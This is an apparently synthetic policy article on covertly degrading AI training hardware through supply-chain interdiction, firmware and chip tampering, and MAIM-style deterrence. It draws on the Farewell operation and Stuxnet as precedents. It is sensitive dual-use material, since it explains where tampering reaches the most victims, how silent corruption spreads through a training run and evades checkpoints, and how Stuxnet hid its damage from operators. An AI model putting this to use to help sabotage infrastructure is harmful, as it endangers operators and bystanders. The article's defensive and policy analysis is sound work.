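# Supply-Chain Interdiction and Hardware Tampering as Covert Means of Degrading AI Compute

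## AI training hardware and the points where it can be tampered with

Supply-chain interdiction means intercepting goods on their way to a buyer, altering them and sending them on. Hardware tampering is a broader term for any secret change to a device at any point in its life, from extra circuitry in a chip's design to altered firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware). Both matter to AI policy because the most capable AI systems are trained at a few very large computing sites, and the equipment in those sites is handled by many parties in many countries.

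A state that feared a rival's AI project could try to slow it by tampering with its training hardware. This is usually called covert degradation, which means secretly making a rival's machines slower, less reliable or less accurate without visibly destroying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a deterrence proposal partly on this possibility. Under the proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

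### Why one bad machine matters

An AI accelerator, often called a GPU, is a chip built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A typical server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. A training run is the calculation that produces a model, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators. The model is a very long list of numbers called weights.

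The run proceeds in steps. In the simplest arrangement every accelerator holds a copy of the same weights and receives a different slice of the training data. It works out a gradient, a list of small corrections that would have reduced the model's error on that slice. The accelerators then exchange gradients over the network, average them, and all apply the same average. With N accelerators, gradients g₁ to g_N and a step size η, the update is:

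new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

No accelerator can finish a training step until the last gradient arrives, so the slowest accelerator determines how long the step takes. If one accelerator in a group of 10,000 runs 10 percent slow, it delays training nearly as much as if all 10,000 did.

Errors spread the same way. An error of size e in one gradient shifts the average of N gradients by e/N, which is negligible when N is large and e is small. But a huge error, or a result that is no longer a valid number, can spoil every copy of the model in one step. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split each copy across many chips. A wrong result on one of these chips goes straight into the next chip's calculation, with no averaging to dilute it.

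Operators save complete copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a crash, which limits the damage when a machine fails. Checkpoints help much less against silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message, because every checkpoint saved afterward includes the effects of that result. Silent corruption also occurs in large fleets without sabotage, so deliberate corruption can be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

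### From design to repair

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design many of the leading AI accelerators, sometimes with outside help. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom is Google's long-running partner on its chips, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs has support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Engineers at all these companies can alter the circuits, as can the suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks. A hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits is called a hardware Trojan. One added during design ends up in every chip of that model, and so reaches every buyer, including any on the saboteur's side. Unless software can work around the flaw, the designer has to correct the design, wait months for new chips and replace the old ones. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of ways to check designs with language models, warns that flaws introduced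 before fabrication can still be undetected when chips are deployed.

Fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon wafers, is done mostly by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes the vast majority of world capacity at 3 nanometers, one of the processes used for current accelerators, to TSMC. The company's process engineers have access to this stage, as do the makers of the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A changed mask would affect every buyer of the chip. Changing only a few wafers would affect fewer buyers, but the saboteur would have to track those wafers to the right customer. In both cases, the only remedy would be to scrap the affected chips.

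Tampering during fabrication also leaves defenders with the fewest other safeguards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of protections for AI labs that expect attack by the most capable states. It points out that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor, a hidden way into the device, that bypasses every other safeguard. Encryption and attestation (a device's cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it runs) depend on the same circuits that may have been altered.

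*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted study by the US firm Gladstone AI that relies on unnamed interviewees, asserts that Chinese spies and saboteurs have probably infiltrated TSMC heavily. It supports this with lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 in which TSMC accused early employees of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC of stealing its technology. Such theft is weak evidence that saboteurs could alter TSMC's chips unnoticed.

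The bare silicon then goes to packaging, where TSMC sets the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that the leading AI chips rely on this method. The memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung, gain access at this stage, and a bad batch of memory could end up in several designers' products. After bonding, an owner cannot swap a single memory stack and must replace the whole accelerator. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan in 2025, and a plant due in Arizona in 2028 would add only about a tenth of TSMC's target.

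Many more companies become involved at board assembly. According to Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, a single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. One of these parts is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors and keeps running when the server is off. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, has 70 percent of the world market for these controllers and that every Nvidia DGX server contains one of its controllers. Tampering at ASPEED would therefore reach much of the industry, rather than just one assembly plant's customers. Owners could replace the affected boards if they could identify them.

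Firmware is installed at the factory and changes with every update. The vendor's programmers can alter it, as can anyone who breaks into the vendor's network and obtains the means to sign updates. A tampered official update would reach every customer who installs it, while an intruder with access to one machine can change only that machine. Firmware tampering is the easiest kind to reverse because the owner can overwrite the firmware with a clean copy. To do this, the owner needs a copy known to be clean and a way of writing it that the tampered firmware does not control.

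Interdiction in the strict sense happens during shipping, when freight forwarders, warehouse staff and customs officers handle the crates. Criminals already exploit this stage. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes thefts worth hundreds of millions, by thieves who hack accounts, spoof GPS signals and funnel hardware to China. Unlike a thief, a saboteur has to deliver a crate that looks untouched. Diversion, which means moving export-controlled goods to a buyer or country that may not have them, adds middlemen whom neither the maker nor the final user has vetted. Tampering in transit is attractive because it reaches only one consignment and one buyer, but the buyer can undo it by rejecting the shipment. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, by X-ray, material analysis and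 electrical tests.

Installation brings in builders, electricians and cooling engineers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports Gladstone's finding that many critical data center parts come mostly or exclusively from China. Tampered power or cooling equipment could stop a calculation but would not falsify its results. The effect would be limited to one site, but repairs may be slow because many of these parts are on back-order for years.

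Hardware can still be tampered with after a data center opens, because parts fail and their replacements come through the same suppliers. A data center that passed every check on its first day can receive a tampered part a year later. The people with access are the site's own technicians, the vendors' field engineers and the staff of repair depots. A tampered spare affects a server or a rack, and technicians can remove it by swapping the part again.

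Tampering earlier in the supply chain affects more buyers and is harder to remove, but it is also harder to target. A state whose own companies buy the same chips has good reason to prefer tampering during shipping, installation or repair, where it can choose its victim, even though the victim can recover more easily.

### Spying, tracking, degrading, disabling

Public debate about "backdoors" tends to conflate four aims. Spying copies information from a machine. Tracking establishes where the machine is, for instance through location verification, in which a chip or its owner proves roughly where the chip is. Degrading makes the machine work worse. Disabling stops it, perhaps through a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner shut a device down remotely. A single implant, meaning hardware or code secretly added to a device to give an outsider access or control, might serve any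 of these aims.

Espionage and degradation require different defenses. Thiergart and colleagues would physically cap the data that can leave the systems holding a model's weights. This would constrain a spy, who has to send data out, but it would do nothing about an accelerator that calculates wrongly. Tracking chips doesn't affect their computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat it separately from sabotage. They want states to know where chips are in order to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, while they treat sabotage as part of deterrence between great powers.

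Disabling AI hardware is hard to overlook, and it need not involve the supply chain. A former special forces operator told the interviewers for *America's Superintelligence Project* that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center. The site's security lead estimated that restoring it would take six months to a year. These are two people's estimates about one site, but if they are even roughly right, tampering with chips is an expensive way to do damage. Its advantage is deniability, which matters because degradation works only while the victim blames ordinary faults.

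Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, see attackers shifting from breaking in and stealing data toward slowing AI systems and reducing their accuracy. For hardware, they support this with academic research on what Trojans and similar attacks could do.

### Makers, interceptors and insiders

A hardware maker can tamper with its own products without breaking in, because it writes the firmware, signs the updates and can reach every customer. Its home government may be able to compel it to do so. The maker also has the most to lose, because if one customer found the change, customers everywhere would have reason to leave. A state that intercepts a shipment doesn't need the maker's cooperation, but it has to learn of the shipment, open it, alter the hardware and reseal it before anyone asks about the delay. An innocent maker may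 then be blamed for the tampering. An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access, sometimes on a state's behalf. How much an insider can affect depends on the job. A firmware engineer at a supplier can affect thousands of sites, while a data center technician can affect one.

Thiergart and colleagues plan against all three. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose to counter it by screening suppliers' developers, buying from several suppliers where the market allows, testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance, and letting nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas.

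Sources disagree about whether measures like these can be enough. A former intelligence official quoted anonymously in *America's Superintelligence Project* says the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to installation. No state today has that control over leading accelerators, which commonly combine American design, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rival states wanting a data center both could trust would need confidence that no supplier, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced vulnerabilities. It suggests this might take years of joint work, but leaves open the possibility that several layers of ordinary security could be enough even on hardware nobody fully trusts.

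### The public record as of December 2026

There is no known public case of a state sabotaging another state's AI hardware. This is based on one search of news coverage and on the surveys and threat assessments discussed here. Court files or Chinese-language sources might contain one.

The search found demonstrations and warnings. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounts how University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Operators would notice a drop that large, so the attack is a poor model of covert degradation. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers an Eclypsium report on how altered firmware could subtly bias a model, for example toward writing insecure code. The report describes a risk rather than an actual incident, and Eclypsium sells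 protection against that risk.

*Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, relays US agencies' warnings about prepositioning, in which state-sponsored hackers gain hidden access to critical infrastructure in peacetime so that they can disrupt it later. The warnings concern infrastructure networks generally. Iran's security chief has openly threatened to strike AI data centers if the war with the United States resumes, according to Warwick (2026) in *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*.

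The nearest precedent is malware from 2005 that attacked ordinary Windows computers, not AI hardware. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) reports that it spread across networks and altered high-precision engineering and physics programs so that they returned slightly wrong results. Because it infected neighboring machines, repeating a calculation on one of them would probably have given the same wrong answer. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says its operators deployed it against Iran. SentinelLABS is more guarded, and has not identified all the programs the malware targeted.

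The Fast16 malware shows why the lack of documented tampering with AI hardware is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Somebody uploaded its main component to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly a decade before SentinelLABS published its analysis. At the time of publication, only one of the service's scanning engines classed the file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

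## Faulty technology for Soviet buyers in the Farewell operation

In the early 1980s the CIA slipped altered chips, machinery and technical plans to Soviet agents who thought they were stealing the real thing. The operation relied on information from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. Most of what the public knows about it goes back to *Duping the Soviets* (1996), a CIA journal article by Gus Weiss, the economist on the US National Security Council staff who conceived the operation.

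### How the Soviets ordered stolen technology

The Soviet leadership set up Directorate T of the KGB in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. Line X, its operating arm, often placed officers in official delegations. Weiss recalls an agricultural delegation of 100 in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In March 1974, following a study led by Weiss, President Nixon barred the sale of the largest computers to communist countries. Soviet engineers then had to design such machines themselves, using whatever technology Line X could steal. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how a state committee generally turned to the intelligence services for whatever it could not get openly or legally.

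According to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), designers in 12 Soviet industries sent requests for Western technology to a Military Industrial Commission, which approved and funded them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. A request could name the exact model, the Western company that had it and sometimes the person to approach. Documents on the US space shuttle's control system were worth more than 50,000 rubles, or roughly $140,000. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year. Collectors met about a third of them, and the rest stayed open. Weiss puts Line X's success rate at two-thirds to three-quarters, perhaps because he counts over a longer period.

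Vetrov was an engineer who evaluated what Line X collected. Starting in the spring of 1981, he gave the French about 4,000 documents, including summaries of what the Soviets had obtained and what they still wanted, along with the names of more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him privately at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the material reached the CIA the next month. Stephen Meyer, an MIT specialist on the Soviet military, said in 1985 that experts believed the commission papers obtained by France were authentic, according to a New York Times article in the CIA's online archive.

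In January 1982 Weiss took his proposal to William Casey, the director of the CIA. American intelligence would supply items on the Soviet list, altered so that they looked genuine on arrival and failed later. Earlier, when US officials discovered that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a dummy company, they had intercepted the shipping container, filled it with sandbags and enclosed a rude note. That stopped one delivery, but the KGB also learned that the Americans had found the dummy company. Weiss instead wanted deliveries to continue. Casey liked the idea, Reagan approved it, and the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies.

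The plan needed both the list and the secrecy of the purchases. The CIA knew from the list what to alter, and nobody had to persuade the Soviets to want items they had already requested. Because the purchases were secret, Soviet engineers could not ask the manufacturer why a chip kept failing or return it for a replacement. Their own institutions made matters worse. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a retelling for a journal of former intelligence officers, relays the historian Derek Leebaert's account that factory managers took the blame for breakdowns while the KGB insisted that its goods were the best in the West.

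### The damage Weiss reports

According to Weiss, the operation got doctored chips into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines onto a gas pipeline, and its defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He does not name the plants or products or give any dates.

Other writers repeat the claim about chips, but they mostly rely on Weiss, who may be the only original source. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, says the chips passed Soviet acceptance tests and later failed now and then. Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* prints this account in an excerpt from Reed's memoir and notes that he drew on Weiss's unpublished papers. The columnist William Safire, who had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, told a similar story in a column that the Taipei Times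 (2004) reprinted.

Leebaert, as quoted by Oleson, adds a detail missing from Weiss's article. He says the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam, modified to work normally for the first few months. A rigged tester would have been a shrewd choice because one machine tests thousands of chips. The Soviet list included such equipment, but the example in the Pentagon's 1985 paper, a Fairchild memory tester, evidently worked properly, since copying it saved the Soviets several hundred person-years of work.

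Weiss's article is the only source for the turbines. The only other support for his account of the chemical plants and the tractor factory is Reed's general remark that bogus software disrupted factory output, whereas Weiss blames defective plans. Both men may be describing real incidents, but nobody could check them without knowing which factories were involved.

Weiss also says the Pentagon passed the Soviets misleading information on stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defense, and this claim has better outside support. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* relays an Aviation Week report that the Defense Department had published false technical data for more than two years on projects including stealth aircraft and high-speed microchips. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former officials describe faked missile defense data meant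 to deceive Moscow. Neither report concerns altered hardware, and both state that the deception also misled Congress.

Weiss's claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected is also doubtful. It is apparently based on a conversation with a NASA administrator. The Soviet shuttle completed an uncrewed orbital flight in 1988, so if the design was a trap, it was not very effective.

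### The pipeline explosion

Reed's memoir, *At the Abyss* (2004), contains the most famous story about the operation. The Soviets wanted software to control a new pipeline carrying gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe, and a KGB operative set out to steal it from a Canadian supplier. US intelligence altered the software first. The altered software ran the pumps and valves normally for a while, then raised the pressure until the pipeline exploded. Reed says the fire was visible from space and that the Air Force's intelligence chief rated the blast at three kilotons.

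Reed was not directly involved, and his story differs from Weiss's published account, which mentions flawed turbines but no software or explosion. Weiss may have withheld details because the episode was still secret in 1996, and he had died by the time Reed's book came out. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed obtained the CIA's approval to publish, but that approval does not necessarily mean the agency confirmed his story.

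Vasily Pchelintsev, who would have known about such a blast, flatly denied it. In 1982 he headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region, the likely site. He told The Moscow Times that Reed must mean an explosion about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk that April, which a government commission blamed on bad construction. Workers had laid the pipe without a bend to absorb changes in temperature and without weights to hold it down in the marsh. On a warm day it expanded and rose out of the ground. When the night turned cold it shrank, snapped and threw off a spark, and the flame set fire to a second pipeline 12 meters away. Nobody was hurt, and crews rebuilt the pipes in a day. They served the city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe. Pchelintsev had an obvious motive to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB, and the newspaper found nobody at the pipeline software company who could confirm his version.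 But his account is specific, and he said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

The dates also count against Reed's account. The April explosion came only about three months after Reagan approved the plan in January 1982. Reed says the shipments took a few months to begin, and in an interview that Oleson quotes, he says the software was set to run for four or five months before it misbehaved. Even if the altered software had reached Siberia in April and gone into service the same day, it could not have caused an explosion before August. Reed dates the explosion to the summer, which leaves almost no time for theft, delivery, testing and installation. The pipeline to Western Europe was also still under construction in 1982, so it is unclear what the software would have controlled.

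The National Security Archive, a private group that obtains and publishes US government records, looked for primary sources on the explosion. It reported in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, a post on its blog Unredacted, that it had found none, was relying largely on Reed, and had filed freedom of information requests. The post places the blast around Halloween, which would fit the timetable better, but gives no source for that date.

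Reed says officials wrote no memoranda about the project because they distrusted a new computer network at the White House. That could explain the lack of records in Washington, but not the lack of witnesses, which is the reason UC San Diego's *Cyber Attack* (2014), a post on a scholarly blog, gives for doubting the story. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no press reports from 1982 confirming the blast, although reports of other Soviet pipeline accidents appeared in those years. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the blast, and that experts thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

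The explosion probably did not happen as Reed describes it. The wider operation is much more credible, because Weiss took part in it and the CIA published his account. How much harm the operation did is still unknown.

### When suspicion does the damage

Weiss told Casey that the operation would succeed even if a double agent warned the KGB, because the Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected and would probably reject it.

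There is little evidence of whether the Soviets came to distrust the technology they acquired. Reed says they discovered the sabotage in 1985 and could no longer tell sound equipment from bogus. Weiss says nobody ever detected it, in which case the general distrust he predicted had no cause. Reed's date is plausible because 1985 was the year the Farewell story surfaced in France and the Pentagon printed sample entries from the Soviet list. The Soviets could then see that the Americans knew what Line X was trying to acquire. Distrust could have spread widely because, according to a declassified study at the National Archives, a single Technical Center handled both the requests and the stolen goods. But neither Reed nor Oleson cites a Soviet record of equipment scrapped or retested, and Oleson's report of alarm among Soviet ministers comes from an online documentary.

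Weiss's argument can still hold in principle, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose a sound machine is worth V to the buyer, a sabotaged one does harm L, and the buyer believes that a fraction p of the machines are sabotaged. Using all of them untested is then worth, per machine:

(1 − p) × V − p × L

The expected value of using a machine falls below zero once p, the probability that it is bad, exceeds V / (V + L), where V is the benefit from a good machine and L is the harm from a bad one. If L is four times V, the threshold is one in five. A buyer who believes a rumor that more than a fifth of the machines are bad will therefore expect to do better by discarding them all, even if every one is sound.

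Testing can rescue the purchase. If a test costs c per machine, catches a fraction d of the bad ones and never rejects a sound one, the value becomes:

(1 − p) × V − p × (1 − d) × L − c

If V is 1, L is 4 and p is 0.3, untested machines are worth −0.5 each on average. A test that catches 90 percent of the bad ones raises the average to 0.58 before testing costs, so the buyer can keep using most of the goods. A test that catches only 20 percent raises it to just −0.26 before costs, so the buyer still does better to discard everything.

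Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly. Weiss had planned for that, and the doctored chips were supposed to pass an acceptance test and fail later. Finding a delayed fault means running the part for months or taking it apart. This was hard for the Soviets because many of their requests were for a single sample, which a destructive test would use up. They also had poor alternatives to stolen technology. Weiss estimated that they were more than a decade behind in computers, so discarding what they had stolen would have set them back badly. A buyer with good products of its own loses much less by refusing suspect ones.

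Exposure also hurts the saboteur, because a warned buyer checks more carefully. Western governments closed the channel themselves when they expelled or exposed the people who had been carrying the doctored goods home. Weiss counts about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The collapse of Line X in Europe is the operation's best-supported result, and it came from the names in Vetrov's documents rather than from any altered product.

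Suspicion also spread to the French side. Weiss writes that Mitterrand came to believe the CIA had planted Vetrov from the start to test whether France would share the material, and that he dismissed the head of the French service over it.

On the risk of a crisis, Reed thinks Moscow could not complain without admitting the thefts. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, disagrees in that paper's *Farewell Dossier*, arguing that the Soviets could have taken a deadly explosion to the United Nations or answered it with one on American soil, and that they might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack. Reed's own story gives Bivens some support, because in it the American air defense command fears a missile launch until Weiss reassures his colleagues. Even if the explosion is a legend, any sabotage that a government hides from its own military would carry this danger.

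### Smuggled AI servers

A buyer of smuggled AI servers has some of the same weaknesses as Line X's customers. US export controls bar many Chinese organizations from buying the best accelerators, and some of these organizations get them through middlemen.

Such a buyer cannot easily ask the manufacturer to confirm a serial number, honor a warranty or replace a failing part, because each request could reveal the diversion. The buyer may also have to get firmware updates from unofficial copies, which gives a saboteur another opportunity to tamper with the equipment. Some faults are normal in diverted equipment because the middleman may have mixed in used or badly repaired components, so a buyer who finds one may blame a dishonest dealer rather than a foreign intelligence service.

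Buyers of AI servers can test them more thoroughly than Soviet buyers could test their purchases in the 1980s. A buyer with hundreds of identical servers can run the same calculation on all of them and compare the answers. The buyer can also run them at full load for weeks, measure their speed and power use, overwrite the firmware, and cut one open for inspection at little cost. Attestation can help expose a counterfeit chip, though not necessarily a change elsewhere on the board. These checks would quickly find slow servers and those that fail early, but they would be much less reliable at finding a fault that appears rarely or only in very large jobs. Comparing answers also fails if every server has the same flaw, as with the Fast16 malware, so the buyer needs machines from another source for comparison.

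The ratio of L to V also depends on how the buyer uses the servers. In training, one bad accelerator can disrupt a whole run, so L may be hundreds or thousands of times V. If it is 1,000 times V, the threshold for discarding everything drops to about one machine in 1,000. Buyers could then keep smuggled servers out of the largest training runs on suspicion alone. Suspicion would matter less for running finished models, where a few accelerators work together and an error affects only the answers they produce. Buyers would therefore probably move suspect servers to less sensitive work instead of scrapping them. Some would also turn to Chinese-made accelerators, an alternative that Soviet computer engineers mostly lacked, and the extra demand would help China's chip industry.

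Doctored servers could easily reach the wrong people. Entries on the Soviet list recorded which ministry wanted an item and who was supposed to get it, but an order for smuggled accelerators may come from a shell company that hides the final user. A dealer can also resell to someone who pays more, so a server meant for a military laboratory could end up in a university or a hospital, where a wrong result might hurt a patient. Even Line X had intermediaries, and Oleson reports that about half its material came through East European services. He also relays a claim that the CIA later put doctored parts into a nuclear smuggling network that supplied both Iran and Libya. A saboteur can lower the risk by altering only goods that a known buyer has already ordered, but this requires a source as well placed as Vetrov.

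Reed defended the Farewell operation by arguing that the United States tampered only with technology the Soviets stole, not with technology it sold abroad. That distinction would be hard to maintain with AI accelerators, because the smuggled ones are the same models that companies around the world buy legally. If someone discovered a chip that had been tampered with, lawful customers would have reason to doubt their own chips.

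## Sabotaged parts and code in Iran's nuclear programme

Iran bought much of its early nuclear equipment through smugglers and middlemen, which left it open to the kind of tampering the Soviet Union suffered in the Farewell operation. Over roughly two decades, foreign intelligence services, by most accounts American and Israeli, supplied Iran with faulty parts, flawed weapon plans, malware and finally explosives.

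The sabotage was aimed mainly at uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that bombs and most reactors need, so Iran turns the uranium into a gas and slowly separates out that isotope in centrifuges, whose rotors spin about 1,000 times a second. At the Natanz enrichment plant, pipes connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly counted the cascades and recorded how much enriched uranium they produced. Nobody has such figures for the Farewell operation, so Iran is a much better test of how far secret sabotage can slow a technical programme.

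### Pumps, power supplies and weapon plans

In 2003 and 2004 IAEA inspectors found vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya that looked sound but did not work properly. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, a summary of a 2008 New York Times article, reports that the inspectors traced the pumps from a German manufacturer, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It also reports that three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for both countries. Tinner had worked since the 1970s with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani whose smuggling network supplied Iran's first centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* warns against merging whatever the family did for the CIA with the laboratories' work on the pumps, so it should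 not be assumed that the Tinners delivered them.

Saboteurs also tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey, according to a New York Times report cited in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Albright et al. believe these units were frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, and describe the damage at Natanz's pilot plant as limited.

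Operation Merlin was riskier. In February 2000 the CIA tried to give Iran a flawed blueprint for a nuclear weapon component, hoping Iranian scientists would waste years on it. We Are The Mighty, a military news and entertainment site, retells the story from journalist James Risen's 2006 book *State of War*. In Risen's account, the Russian scientist who delivered the plans quickly noticed something wrong and hinted at it in a letter he left with them. Iran could then have corrected the errors and kept the rest. In 2015 a jury convicted a former CIA officer of leaking the story. Government witnesses at the trial denied that the agency had bungled the operation.

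There is no public evidence that Iran learned anything from the plans, but the danger Risen describes is real. A buyer learns very little from a faulty pump, but a faulty blueprint has to be mostly correct to fool an expert, and an expert who compares it with other designs may find the errors. A state that passed doctored chip designs to a rival would run the same risk.

### How Stuxnet hid the damage

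Stuxnet was malware that attacked Natanz's industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. The fullest technical account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), by a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code.

Langner distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The second, which the attackers introduced in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It drove them about a third too fast for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which made them vibrate. The plant ran normally between attacks.

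Extra breakages did not look suspicious because Iran's centrifuges already broke often. They were copies of a European design from around 1970, and officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his coauthors that as many as 10 percent could fail in a year. Iran had built a protection system that shut off a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. Operators were used to seeing failed machines on their screens, and an official photograph of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit shows two on a screen.

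Langner argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage within this range. The early version monitored the condition of the centrifuges and stopped before it wrecked them. Letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid would have destroyed hundreds at once, but Iranian engineers could have worked out the cause from the wreckage. He thinks the aim was to shorten the machines' lives and make their owners doubt their competence. There is some evidence that this worked. Aanonsen, drawing on the reporter David Sanger, writes that managers at Natanz blamed human error.

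The two versions also hid their attacks from the control room in different ways. The early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack. The later one stopped the controller from updating its record of rotor speeds, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal values. Langner found no replay function in the code for this speed attack, although many accounts, including Aanonsen's, describe replayed recordings. The speed attack was also easier to notice, because anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection would have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed up again.

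### Discovery in 2010

The early version of Stuxnet could spread only if someone opened an infected file in the controller manufacturer's software, probably on an engineer's laptop. The later version copied itself across trusted networks and onto USB sticks. Langner suspects the attackers had lost their direct access to the right computers and needed the malware to reach them by itself. To make this possible, they gave it several previously unknown ways of breaking into Windows and used stolen digital certificates to make it look like legitimate software.

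These additions led to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010 by VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company. The malware's sophistication then attracted the rest of the industry's attention. By then it was spreading far beyond Iran. Contractors who worked at Natanz had carried it to their other clients, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from the plant, because an infected controller could not pass the malware back to a laptop.

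Stuxnet stayed secret for about two and a half years after the early version became active. Someone had uploaded that version to VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was, much as happened later with Fast16. Langner doubts that anyone would have found it if the attackers had not left its disabled code in the later version. The attackers could not call off the operation because the malware could not remove itself from controllers it had already infected.

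It is unclear when Iran realized what was happening. In November 2010 Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, insisted that vigilant staff had caught it before it did any harm. But a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own and had been following his published findings. If so, Iran learned how the sabotage worked from foreign researchers.

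That same month Iran briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without explanation. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have stopped to clean its computers, in which case the malware reduced production even after its discovery.

### Broken centrifuges and lost time

The best-known estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred it from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which showed a sudden change in one of the three halls at Natanz. The table shows how many of that hall's 18 cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum (usually spinning, but without gas) and how many had disconnected centrifuges.

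| Date | Enriching | Under vacuum | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and his coauthors concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000, presumably because they had broken. This was far above the normal rate. Even if 10 percent of its roughly 8,700 centrifuges failed each year, the plant would have lost only about 220 in three months.

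The link to Stuxnet is weaker. The malware contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which almost exactly matches the centrifuge's design speed, and the timing fits Salehi's statement that the attack had begun more than a year earlier. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together, although that would not explain why they ran for months first. Albright's team also could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for. Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation, but nobody has shown how many of the 1,000 centrifuges it broke.

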